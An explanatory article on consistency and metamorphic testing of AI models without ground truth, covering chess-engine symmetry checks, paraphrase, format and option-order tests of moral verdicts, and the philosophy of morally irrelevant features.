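# Consistency tests for AI models when the right answers are unknown

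## How answers can be checked against each other

A consistency test for an AI model is a set of related questions and a pattern that the correct answers must fit. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance of rain in Oslo tomorrow and, in reply to a separate question, a 50% chance of a dry day. The two numbers should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%, so at least one of them is wrong. A tester can find this error today, before knowing whether it will rain.

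Researchers use consistency tests when they lack ground truth, meaning a correct answer that they know independently of the model. For many tasks, ground truth is easy to obtain. A program can compare a short mathematical answer with the right one, or run a piece of code to see whether it works. But *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that open-ended writing often has neither a single right answer nor a rule that could check it. Developers then rely on human ratings, or on a second model that imitates them, so the grading has the same limits as the human raters.

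Sometimes people cannot supply the right answer. Nobody can check a forecast about the US Senate in 2035 until that year. The question may also exceed human ability, as when a chess engine that beats every grandmaster evaluates a position. Or people may dispute the answer, as when one court overturns another or philosophers disagree about most hard moral questions. Bail decisions have an extra difficulty, because nobody can observe whether it would have been safe to release a suspect who stays in jail.

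### An idea from software testing

Software engineers met this problem long before language models existed. They use the word *oracle* for any means of telling whether an output is right, and many programs have no practical one. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. A tester can confirm that the route follows real links, but can hardly confirm that no shorter route exists. However, the tester can run the program again with the start and destination swapped. If every link is equally long in both directions, the shortest distance must be the same. The tester can also pick a point along the reported route, run the program from the start to that point and from that point to the destination, and check that the two distances add up to the original one. In the paper's worked example,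 a faulty program returned a distance of 34, and these reruns exposed the fault without anyone having to work out the true distance.

In another of their examples, a program solved three simultaneous equations correctly, so substituting the solution back into the equations would not have revealed a fault. But when the tester swapped the second and third equations, which cannot affect the solution, the program reported that no solution existed.

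Chen and colleagues named the method metamorphic testing because each new test case evolves from an earlier one. The rule that links the outputs is called a metamorphic relation. For an AI model, it is a consistency relation, meaning that if questions are related in a certain way, their correct answers must also be related in a certain way. A set of answers that breaks the relation is called a violation.

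The procedure has hardly changed since. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reviewed 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with language models. In their account, the tester picks a source input, transforms it into a follow-up input, runs the system on both, and checks whether the outputs satisfy the required relation. They define this relation as a necessary condition of correctness, so every correct system satisfies it, but many incorrect ones may too.

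Checking answers against each other is appealing largely because it takes less work than writing an answer key. An answer key needs a label for every question, whereas a relation has to be written only once. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains that the relation can then be used on as many automatically generated inputs as the tester wants to run.

### The argument in symbols

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied the method to questions whose answers are beyond human knowledge and not merely expensive to obtain. Let *f* be the model, x₁, …, xₙ some inputs, and y₁, …, yₙ the true answers, which exist although nobody knows them. P is a condition on inputs and Q a condition on answers. The consistency relation is the claim that whenever the inputs satisfy P, the truths satisfy Q:

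P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(y₁, …, yₙ)

The tester finds inputs that satisfy P, collects the model's outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ), and checks whether they satisfy Q. The true answers for these inputs must satisfy Q, so if the outputs do not, at least one of them is wrong.

In their example, a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. A team cannot win the tournament without getting through the group stage, so the model must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of doing that. Here P is the fact that winning requires getting through the group stage, and Q is the inequality between the two probabilities. If the model answers 50% for winning and 40% for getting through the group stage, at least one of those answers is wrong, however Argentina performs.

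Human judgment enters only through P and Q. A person who can't tell which side is better in a chess position can still see that one diagram is another turned upside down, and the argument needs nothing more. A violation shows that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but it doesn't show which one, or whether both are.

Testers can use inconsistent answers to calculate a minimum error rate. If the correct answers to each pair of questions must satisfy a known relation, no question appears in more than one pair, and a fifth of the pairs violate the relation, then at least a tenth of all the answers are wrong, because each violating pair contains at least one wrong answer. Testers can also calculate a minimum size for an error. If two numerical outputs should be equal but differ by *d*, at least one is off by *d*/2 or more, because no true value can be closer than *d*/2 to both.

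### Sound tests and missed errors

A consistency test is sound if the relation it checks between answers really holds for its questions, so that every violation is a real error. Fluri and colleagues mainly used rules that hold without exception, accepting that they would find fewer errors so that they could trust each one. Rewording a question is a less reliable basis for a test than the geometry of a chessboard, because a paraphrase can change the meaning. They had a model write paraphrases and checked them by hand, but acknowledged that some bad ones might remain.

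Many failed tests can be false alarms. Terragni and co-workers ran about 560,000 tests, from 36 relations, on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. On average 18% of the tests failed, and for some relations up to 80% did. The group read 937 of the failures and found that only around 62% were real errors. A false alarm can occur when a misspelling turns one word into another, or when two outputs differ but are both acceptable. If the 62% held for all the failures, about 11% of the tests would have found real errors.

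Careful design can reduce false alarms, but it cannot keep consistency tests from missing some errors. A chess engine that rates every position a draw passes every test based on the board's symmetries. A model that answers "permissible" to every moral question never changes its verdict when the wording changes. Correct answers are consistent, but wrong answers can be too, so passing a test doesn't prove that the answers are correct. Chen and colleagues made the same point about automatic program checkers in 1998, noting that a rejected output is certainly wrong but an accepted one may be wrong too.

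In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) measured how many errors go undetected when a model's answers are checked against each other. They used questions with known answers, taken from professional finance exams and exercises on financial tables. They gave GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.5 each question along with three altered versions, and scored the agreement between the answers from 0 to 1. There were ten kinds of alteration, including shuffled options, paraphrase and translation. Of 2,014 wrong results, 1,213 (60%) had an agreement of 0.8 or higher, so accepting answers at that level would have let most of the errors through. In 77.7% of those 1,213 cases, the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Still, the odds of an error were about eight times higher where agreement was low.

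Adding a second model helped less than one might hope, because both models were consistently wrong on 159 of their shared questions, about three and a half times as many as would be expected if their failures were independent. Repeating the question does not always help either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that on several questions from GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions, everyone who ran the experiment got the same wrong answer with full agreement across repeats, although the answer key may be wrong for a few of them.

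Passing one test can also be much weaker evidence of consistency than passing another. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) writes relations as logical formulas over true-or-false answers. In a negation test, exactly one of two statements must be true, so two of the four possible pairs of answers pass, and a model that answers at random passes half the time. The paper's transitivity test has three statements: a golden retriever is a dog, every dog is a mammal, and a golden retriever is a mammal. Of the eight possible combinations of answers, only accepting the first two statements and rejecting the third breaks the rule, so random answers pass seven times in eight. A pass rate of 87% is therefore no better than chance on this test, though it would be respectable on the negation test. The paper rates the informativeness of the negation and transitivity constraints at 1.0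 and about 0.193, which are −log₂(1/2) and −log₂(7/8).

### A superhuman chess engine

Chess suits these tests because no human knows the true value of most positions, but even a beginner can verify the symmetries between them. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays at a superhuman level. Leela searches a tree of possible continuations and gives each position a value from −1, a certain loss for the player to move, to 1, a certain win, with 0 for a draw. The researchers let it search 400 nodes of the tree per position and ran it in a deterministic mode, so that evaluating the same position twice would give practically the same value.

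Researchers tested the chess engine Leela with four checks. If a player has only one legal move, the position must have the same value before and after it. If Leela recommends a move, the value should barely change once the player makes it, because the value already assumes best play. If White and Black swap positions and turns, the player to move must have the same prospects as before. If there are no pawns and castling is not possible, rotating or reflecting the board must not change the position's value.

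The first three checks used 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. Pawnless positions with many pieces are rare in real play, so the researchers generated 200,000 artificial ones for the rotations and reflections, giving both sides the same four pieces. For each of these positions, they recorded the largest gap in Leela's values across seven transformations. The table shows the share of positions on which Leela's values differed by more than a given amount.

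| Check | Positions | Gap over 0.05 | Gap over 0.25 | Gap over 0.5 | Gap over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Leela is consistent most of the time, but some of its rare failures are severe. In about 180 of the pawnless positions, its values differed by more than 0.5, a quarter of the whole scale, so at least one of them was off by more than 0.25. Failures also occur outside artificial positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, it estimated Black's chance at 0%, because the move had given White an opportunity to checkmate.

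More search reduces failures, but slowly. On the recommended-move check, increasing the search from 400 nodes to 3,200 cut failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the gap. At 3,200 nodes, 6.5% of positions still had a gap over 0.05.

Random sampling also misses many of the most severe failures. In a separate experiment, the researchers wrote a genetic algorithm to search for them. It starts from 1,000 random boards, keeps those on which Leela disagrees most with itself after a 180° rotation, exchanges pieces between them, makes small random changes and repeats. With Leela at 1,600 nodes and 50,000 positions for each method, the algorithm found up to nine times as many failures as random search. That ratio is for gaps over 0.75, which rose from 0.01% of positions to 0.09%, or from a handful of boards to a few dozen; two repeat runs gave 0.2% and 0.08%. Random search found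 more gaps over 0.05, at 15.0% of positions against roughly 9% for the algorithm.

*Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) gives serious reason not to make too much of results like these. The researchers reran an earlier set of symmetry tests on Stockfish, another superhuman engine, and reproduced the violations at the original search depth of ten half-moves. Greater depth alone did not eliminate the violations on the original test positions, many of which were artificial. On positions from real games, most violations disappeared at a depth of twenty, and for each of 200 realistic positions the researchers found a depth beyond which none occurred. They traced the violations to the order in which Stockfish considers legal moves, which changes when the board is mirrored and leads a shallow search to explore different lines. They concluded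 that this is "not a bug, but a feature" of how engines search.

The conclusion is fair to a point, because a search that gives a position and its mirror image different values has at least one value wrong, whatever the reason. But the replication undermines the case for treating that error as a defect worth repairing, since more search time usually removes the discrepancy. The Leela results suggest the same. Engines in competition search far more than 400 nodes per move, so the rates in the table describe Leela at a fast setting.

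General-purpose language models did far worse on similar tests in late 2025. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested six such models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ran five of the six without extended reasoning. The models evaluated 500 pawnless positions and the same positions after a 180° rotation. Each model's two evaluations were within three pawns of each other on at most 10.6% of the pairs. The models often rejected the rotated position as illegal, and 818 of these replies claimed there was an extra king, although every position had exactly one king on each side. An inconsistency shows that a model made an error but doesn't identify the cause, and here the models were apparently misreading the notation before evaluating the position.

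### Six families of relation

Fluri and colleagues applied the same scheme to forecasts and bail decisions as well as board games. Most of the relations that researchers have tested on language models belong to one of six families. In the table, a credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1.

| Family | Change to the input | Required pattern in the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Ask the same question in other words or another format | The answer stays the same |
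| Symmetry | Swap a feature that has no bearing on the answer, such as a name | The answer stays the same |
| Negation | Ask about a claim and about its denial | The model accepts exactly one of the two |
| Entailment | Ask about some claims and about another that follows from them | The model does not accept the premises and reject the conclusion |
| Ordering | Strengthen a factor that can push the answer only one way, or compare several options in pairs | The answer never moves the other way, and the comparisons never form a circle |
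| Probability | Ask for credences in logically connected claims | The numbers obey the rules of probability |

Rewording and symmetry tests both require a model to give the same answer to two versions of a question. Rewording changes only how the question is phrased, while a symmetry test changes the question itself in a way that should not change the answer, such as by swapping a name. The chess rotations are a symmetry test, and the World Cup example is a probability test.

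One moral case can illustrate all six. A patient tells a doctor in confidence about a plan to attack a former colleague. May the doctor break that confidence to warn the colleague? The duty to keep a secret conflicts with the duty to prevent harm, thoughtful people disagree, and there is no answer key. The argument from P and Q assumes that a true answer exists, which some philosophers deny for questions like this one, and several of the relations need moral assumptions of their own. A tester who grants those assumptions can check a model's verdicts, meaning its yes-or-no or categorical answers, without taking a side. A model that treats confidentiality as absolute can pass every test below, and so can a model that always says the doctor should give the warning.

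- Rewording: "May the doctor warn the colleague?" and "Is it permissible for the physician to alert the colleague?" must get the same verdict.
- Symmetry: the verdict must be the same whether the patient's name is Daniel or Maria.
- Negation: of "warning the colleague is permissible" and "warning the colleague is wrong", the model must accept exactly one.
- Entailment: if the model accepts that doctors may break confidence whenever this is necessary to prevent serious violence, and that it is necessary here, it must accept that this doctor may.
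- Ordering: if the doctor may give the warning when the patient is 10% likely to act on the threat, the doctor may also give it when the likelihood is 90% and all else is equal.
- Probability: the model's credence that the warning is permissible and its credence that the warning is wrong must add up to 1.

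## Rewording tests: the same question asked differently

The simplest consistency relation is paraphrase invariance: if two inputs are wordings of the same question (P), their true answers are the same (Q). When the answers are verdicts, testers usually report a flip rate, the share of test pairs on which the verdict changes when it should not.

Testers have rewritten questions in at least five ways, and not every rewrite satisfies P. The table applies each of the five ways to the case of the doctor and the threatened colleague.

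| Change | Example | Is the question strictly the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | "Doctor" becomes "physician" | Yes, if the words mean the same in this context |
| Option order | "Wrong" comes before "permissible" in the list of answers | Yes |
| Trivial details | The story adds that it was raining | No, but the answer should stay the same if the detail has no moral bearing |
| Narrator | An outsider tells the story instead of the doctor | No, because the identity of the speaker can be evidence |
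| Answer format | The model explains itself before its verdict, or gives advice instead of a verdict | Yes if only the order or place of the instructions changes, no if the possible answers change |

### Everyday dilemmas, edited and retold

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tried several of these changes on the same set of 2,939 posts from early 2025 on r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B each judged every original post three times, and each model's most common verdict on a post became its baseline. A model could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or reply that it needed more information.

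Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then wrote eleven altered versions of each post. Three were surface edits that removed a background sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as a remark that the weather was unusually warm. Two changed the point of view, one retelling the story in the first person without the forum's slang and the other in the third person, calling the narrator "the main person". The remaining six added new information rather than rewording the post, in the form of a persuasive remark, for instance that most people thought the narrator had overreacted. Two reviewers read 100 altered posts and agreed that all kept the central conflict.

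The four models gave 129,156 verdicts on the altered posts. The table shows how often those verdicts differed from the baseline. The last column shows the noise floor, which is how often a model's answer changes when a tester repeats exactly the same question.

| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
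| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

These models choose their words partly at random, so the verdict on a post can change even when the post does not. The rate of such changes is the noise floor. If verdicts change about as often for unedited posts as for edited ones, the tester cannot attribute the changes to the edits. On average, 7.5% of verdicts flipped after the surface edits, slightly below the noise floor, and the flips went in both directions about equally.

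The floor slightly overstates the noise, though, because it counts a post whenever any one of three runs differs, whereas a flip requires one new run to differ from the baseline. When three runs split two to one, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so two single runs would disagree on roughly 5.5% of posts. Noise could still account for most of the average surface rate. For GPT-4.1, the same calculation gives 2.6%, compared with a surface rate of 7.3%, so most of its flips probably came from the edits.

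Noise cannot explain the point-of-view flips. Their rate was at least twice the noise floor for every model, and they followed a pattern, with verdicts moving from blaming one party toward blaming everyone or no one. On 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after the surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. Across all eleven alterations, 58% of flips changed whether the model blamed the narrator at all, which is presumably what the person asking wants to know.

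Some of the surface edits were less trivial than intended. In a post about body image, Gemini removed the sentence that gave the narrator's age, height and weight, and at least three of the four models changed their verdicts. A reader could reasonably think those facts mattered. Emotionally charged details can also have large effects, even when they have no bearing on the case. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), researchers inserted 60 emotional images and stories into existing moral tests, and judgments shifted by 30% or more in some cases, including cases where the right answer was clear.

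### Whether a new narrator brings new evidence

The main objection to the point-of-view result is that the narrator may matter. People who describe their own quarrels tend to leave out what makes them look bad. A careful judge might therefore doubt a first-person account but believe a neutral observer who describes the same events. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that their rewrites can subtly change morally relevant features, such as how deliberate an action seems.

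One of their persuasive edits was to a story whose narrator had questioned a girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which often gives her severe anxiety. Gemini replaced the closing question, which asked whether this was wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the four models then switched from blaming no one to blaming the narrator. The edit didn't change the events, but someone who sees nothing wrong with their behavior is arguably a bit more at fault than someone who asks.

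The objection can't explain most of the flips, because the first-person rewrites kept the same narrator and still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, not far below the 27.3% for the third-person ones. The answer labels are a more likely cause. For the original posts, the models chose from the forum's own labels, such as "You're the Asshole". For the first-person rewrites, they chose from labels such as "At_Fault". Someone can be at fault for forgetting a birthday without being an asshole, so the two prompts arguably asked different questions. The 24.3% flip rate is a real effect, but it combines changes in the narrator's point of view, the style and the labels.

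The point-of-view flips also moved blame onto the main person more often (1,852 times) than off them (1,254 times). If the models had been discounting self-serving stories, a neutral retelling should have cleared that person more often. Asking who is "at fault" rather than who is the "asshole" sets a lower bar for blame, which would produce this result.

A better test would keep the labels and the style fixed and change only the speaker. The tester could also state in both versions that everyone involved accepts the account as complete, to remove the reason for distrust. Readers who have seen only one version could then list the facts they learned, and the tester could drop any pair whose lists differ. If the verdicts still changed with the speaker, it would be hard to argue that the model was responding to evidence.

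### Changing the answer format

The same researchers also changed the instructions while keeping the dilemma the same. In the standard version, the model gave its verdict and then explained it. In a second version, it explained first. In a third, the researchers moved the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that developers use to set up a model's task. Neither change adds evidence or alters the possible verdicts, so the correct answer must stay the same. Explaining first might lead to a better verdict, but in that case the verdict in the standard version was wrong.

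On a sample of 1,200 texts, the three versions of the question produced the same verdict 67.6% of the time. Among the unaltered posts in the sample, asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions changed 22.5%. GPT-4.1 had been the most consistent model when the identical question was repeated, but moving the instructions changed 39% of its verdicts, ten times the rate for identical repeats.

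These rates are not directly comparable with those for edited posts. The sample had equal numbers of texts in which GPT-4.1 blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone and no one. In the full collection, more than half of the baseline verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts flip least. The sample therefore had a larger share of fragile cases, and its noise floor was probably above 8.3%, though it is very unlikely that noise alone reached 39%.

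A fourth version gave the models only the post, with no instructions, and a classifier model sorted their replies into verdicts. The inferred verdict differed from the standard one 55% of the time, and the share of replies blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. This is weak evidence of inconsistency, because the models no longer had to judge anyone and often just gave advice. The classifier also matched two human raters on only 47.5% and 55.9% of a validation sample.

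Other changes of format also alter the question. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) compares asking models whether they agree with a single moral option with asking them to choose among several, and finds that their preferences differ between the formats. Some of this difference may be legitimate, since a person can agree with one statement and still prefer another. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), the standard prompt included instructions to weigh ethics, feasibility and conflict resolution. With a neutral prompt that omitted those criteria, all 12 models chose alternatives to the original two options less often. Instructions about what to weigh are part of the question, so the models may simply have been following them.

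In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, models that reasoned at length before answering depended only slightly less on the format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three structured versions 69.2% of the time with extended thinking and 67.8% without it. For DeepSeek, the figures were 61.3% for the reasoning model R1 and 58.6% for V3. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) kept the questions fixed and compared instant answers with reasoned ones, taking the majority of three runs in each mode. Reasoning changed 1% of verdicts for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Because reasoning changed so few verdicts, it is unlikely to correct many inconsistent ones.

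### Reordering the options

Changing the order of two answers doesn't change what they mean, so option order is the strictest rewording test. Testers have used it on moral questions for years. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) put 1,367 scenarios to 28 models. In 687 scenarios, one action was clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian. The other 680 had no clearly better action, including one in which a terminally ill mother asks for help to end her life. The researchers used three templates, which asked for a letter, the chosen action in full, or a comparison of the two actions. They used each template with the actions in both orders, which gave six forms of each question.

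They sampled several answers to each form *z* and estimated p_z, the model's probabilities of choosing each action. Their consistency score compares these with the average over all the forms, p̄:

consistency = 1 − (1/|Z|) Σ_z KL(p_z ‖ p̄)

Here |Z| is the number of forms, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A model that picks the same action every time scores 1. A model that always picks whichever action comes first chooses each action in half of the forms, so its average is 50–50, each form is one bit away from that average, and the score is 0. But a model that chooses between the two actions at random, with equal probability in every form, also scores 1 because its probabilities never change. Scherrer and colleagues therefore also reported the model's uncertainty within each form.

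Together, the two measures identified three small OpenAI models, text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001, that were confident in their answers to each form of a question but gave different answers to different forms, even when one action was clearly better. The researchers read the replies and traced the inconsistency to the order of the options and the choice of template.

Newer models are generally steadier, with some exceptions. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how models give way to users, had each model answer each item 33 times, 12 of them with the options reversed. All 33 answers were identical in 82.7% of model-item pairs, and on average the models favored the first option by 2.1 percentage points. Order had a much larger effect on GPT-5 mini's answers to some follow-up questions. The model favored the last option by 23.3 points when it had to answer yes or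 no, but the first option by 15.8 points when it restated its view openly. A tester who used only one of these formats would have been wrong about the direction of the bias in the other.

Researchers disagree about whether the cause is a preference for a position in the list or for a label such as "A", wherever it appears. *GYROval* (2026) reviews the evidence and cites an experiment on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, in which removing the letters cut one measure of GPT-3.5's bias from 5.5 to 1.0. For a smaller model, Falcon-7B, it fell only from 28.7 to 13.7, so labels don't seem to explain all of the bias. On yes-or-no moral questions, a model may also favor the word "yes" itself. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment that varies these factors in every combination, which separates the effects of position, label and answer word from a bias that depends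 on which moral verdict the word stands for.

The usual remedy for order bias is to ask in both orders and average the results, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) does for pairs of wrongful acts. This keeps the bias out of the final score but hides the inconsistency, because a model that always picks the first option then looks the same as one that picks at random. To measure consistency, testers have to report the results for each order separately.

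### Comparing answers in free text

Flip rates can be calculated only when answers give verdicts to compare, and people rarely ask for moral advice as a multiple-choice question. *SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024) introduced a consistency measure for answers in ordinary prose. A language model wrote five paraphrases of each of 10,000 moral questions, and eleven models answered the paraphrases. A language model then condensed each question and answer into a "rule of thumb", a short moral principle that the answer appears to follow.

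To compare the five rules, they converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated the similarity between every pair. Each rule gets a weight, which is its share of the total similarity:

p_i = Σ_j sim(i, j) / Σ_i Σ_j sim(i, j)

The score, called semantic graph entropy, multiplies the average similarity by the entropy of these weights. Entropy is highest when the weights are equal, which happens when all the rules have about the same overall similarity to the others. In practice the weights are likely to be nearly equal, so the score will mostly follow the average similarity. Higher scores are supposed to mean more consistency, but the published formula seems to contain an error. It would give five identical rules a score of at least 2, yet all the reported scores are below 1.

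GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest score for its answers, 0.681, ahead of GPT-4 at 0.641. The researchers also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Higher temperatures made answers less consistent when identical questions were repeated, but made almost no difference when the questions were paraphrased. The wording was evidently causing variation of its own, which a lower temperature would not remove.

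A low score is weaker evidence of error than a flipped verdict, because two pieces of advice can differ and both be good, and because nobody checked all the paraphrases by hand. The score's correlation with human judgments of whether answers meant the same thing was 0.561, or 0.592 when the researchers applied it to the rules of thumb. This was moderate, though better than the older measures they tried.

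### Order and wording among philosophers

Human experts fail such tests too. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave pairs of moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside academia. One pair came from the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In the Switch case, a bystander diverts the vehicle onto a track where it kills one person. In the Push case, the bystander shoves a person into its path. Among philosophers, 73% rated the two actions as morally equal when Push came first, compared with 54% when Switch came first. Among other academics, the figures were 71% and 55%.

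This is probably because opinions about Switch are less settled. People who have just condemned Push tend to judge Switch more harshly to match, but judging Switch first does less to soften their view of Push.

In a 2015 follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, the same researchers looked for conditions that would shrink the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. Across all participants, 45% rated Push and Switch as equal when Push came first and 24% when Switch came first. Among professors specializing in ethics, the figures were 56% and 26%, though there were only 99 of them. The effect was no smaller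 for philosophers, for people who had to reflect, or for those who said they already had stable opinions on the issue.

An order effect of this kind is not quite a failure of paraphrase invariance, because the first case might teach people something relevant to the second. The follow-up also included a more direct test of rewording. In it, an unusual disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One program saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Some participants read how many would "be saved" and others how many would "die", but the outcomes were the same. In this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble under the "die" wording and 32% under the "saved" wording. The two figures come from different groups, but if the groups were alike, at least 47% of philosophers would have chosen differently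 had they read the other version.

Here too, someone can object that the two wordings ask different questions. "200 people will be saved" might mean at least 200, and "600 people will die" at least 600, in which case switching programs would be rational. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have affected the second case people read in the same way as the first. Instead, choices in the second case moved closer to an even split.

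Later work suggests that expertise may reduce some effects of wording. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five framing effects. In one case, laypeople agreed more that a shark should be diverted from five swimmers toward a fisherman when the question mentioned saving the five than when it mentioned killing the fisherman, while philosophers showed no significant difference. In a version of the disease problem, the wording swayed both groups. Across all five cases, the effect was somewhat smaller for philosophers, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

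## Symmetry tests: swapping morally irrelevant features

Symmetry tests compare verdicts on two cases that differ only in a morally irrelevant detail, such as a person's name. Changing who narrates a person's story falls between a rewording test and a symmetry test.

### No moral difference without some other difference

Symmetry tests rest on the principle that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral fact. Moral philosophers call this supervenience. R. M. Hare gave an example in *The Language of Morals* (1952). If we say that St Francis was a good man, we cannot also say that another man, who was in the same circumstances and behaved in exactly the same way, differed from him only in not being good.

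In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare argued that anyone who judges one case is committed to the same judgment on every case that is alike in the relevant respects. He called this universalizability. In one of his examples, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put debtors in prison. If B decides that A ought to go to prison, B must also accept that B ought to go to prison, unless the two debts differ in some relevant way.

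As a consistency relation, let R(x) be the morally relevant facts of a case x, and V(x) the correct verdict on it:

R(x) = R(x′) ⇒ V(x) = V(x′)

The tester makes x′ from x by changing something outside R, and checks whether the model gives both cases the same verdict.

Supervenience alone can't supply such a test. Any two cases worth comparing differ in something, if only a name, so a changed verdict never violates supervenience. The tester must add the premise that this particular difference is morally irrelevant. Universalizability justifies that premise for names as such, because a universal principle cannot mention an individual, as "Daniel may break promises" does. But "men may break promises and women may not" mentions no individual, so universalizability doesn't rule it out. Hare thought most people would give up such a principle once they imagined themselves on the losing side of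 it, but conceded that a fanatic who would accept even that makes no logical mistake. The tester therefore needs an ethical argument for treating gender as irrelevant.

### Deciding what is irrelevant

Whether a swap is sound depends on the case as well as on the feature.

| Feature | A swap that should not matter | A swap that may matter |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Daniel becomes Mark | Daniel becomes Maria or Mohammed, which also changes the apparent gender or background |
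| Gender | The person who broke a promise is a woman instead of a man | The question is whether an employer may keep someone away from a chemical that harms fetuses |
| Nationality | A tourist who lost a wallet is Danish instead of Dutch | The person wants to vote, or comes from the same country as the person who could help |
| Kinship | Two parents trade places, each with a child in danger | The person in danger is the rescuer's daughter instead of a stranger |
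| Distance | Rescuer and victim are both in Lima instead of both in Oslo | The victim is on another continent instead of across the street |

Few people would defend judging a broken promise by the gender of the person who broke it. The moral relevance of nationality is more disputed. David Miller, in *On Nationality* (1995), argues that people owe more to their compatriots than to foreigners, so a tester who changes a compatriot to a foreigner in a test case may have changed a morally relevant fact.

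Philosophers disagree most about distance and kinship. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Peter Singer compares a child drowning in a nearby pond with a person starving far away. Distance can affect how well someone can help, but Singer holds that it makes no moral difference in itself. Frances Kamm disagrees, arguing that nearness can strengthen a duty to rescue even when everything else is equal.

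Bernard Williams discussed kinship through the case of a man who can save only one of two people, one of whom is his wife. Williams wrote that if the man stops to work out whether morality permits him to choose her, he has "one thought too many". Singer also accepts a good deal of favoritism toward one's own children, but for impartial reasons, chiefly that children do better when parents put them first. The two views can therefore agree on many family cases but disagree about which facts are morally relevant.

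A tester who replaces "your sister" with "a stranger" and demands the same verdict assumes that Williams is wrong. A safer test swaps the people but keeps the relationship the same. If Ana may save her own son before Ben's, then in the same situation Ben may save his own son before Ana's. Defenders of partiality have to accept this, because the principle that parents may put their own children first applies to all parents. Someone who thinks that kinship counts for nothing must also treat Ana and Ben alike. A model that lets only one of them choose their own child has therefore made an error on either view.

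Researchers label their pairs by hand or with another model. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 2,582 pairs of requests that differ only in gender (female or male) or race (black or white). Under their policy, a pair is "invariant" if both versions should get the same response (cooking instructions), "dependent" if the right response uses the demographic information (a list of notable female or male filmmakers), and "agnostic" if either approach is reasonable (advice before a blind date). A language model applied the policy and labeled 1,737 pairs invariant, 379 dependent and 466 agnostic. About a third of the pairs would have been unsafe to use in a symmetry test, even though they differed only in gender or race.

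### Single swaps, and why one number is not enough

The simplest design changes one feature of one person. Suppose that a tester puts *n* dilemmas to a model, first about a man and then about a woman. In *a* of them the woman gets the more favorable verdict, in *b* of them the man does, and in the rest the verdicts match. Two numbers summarize the result:

mean bias = (*a* − *b*) / *n*

flip rate = (*a* + *b*) / *n*

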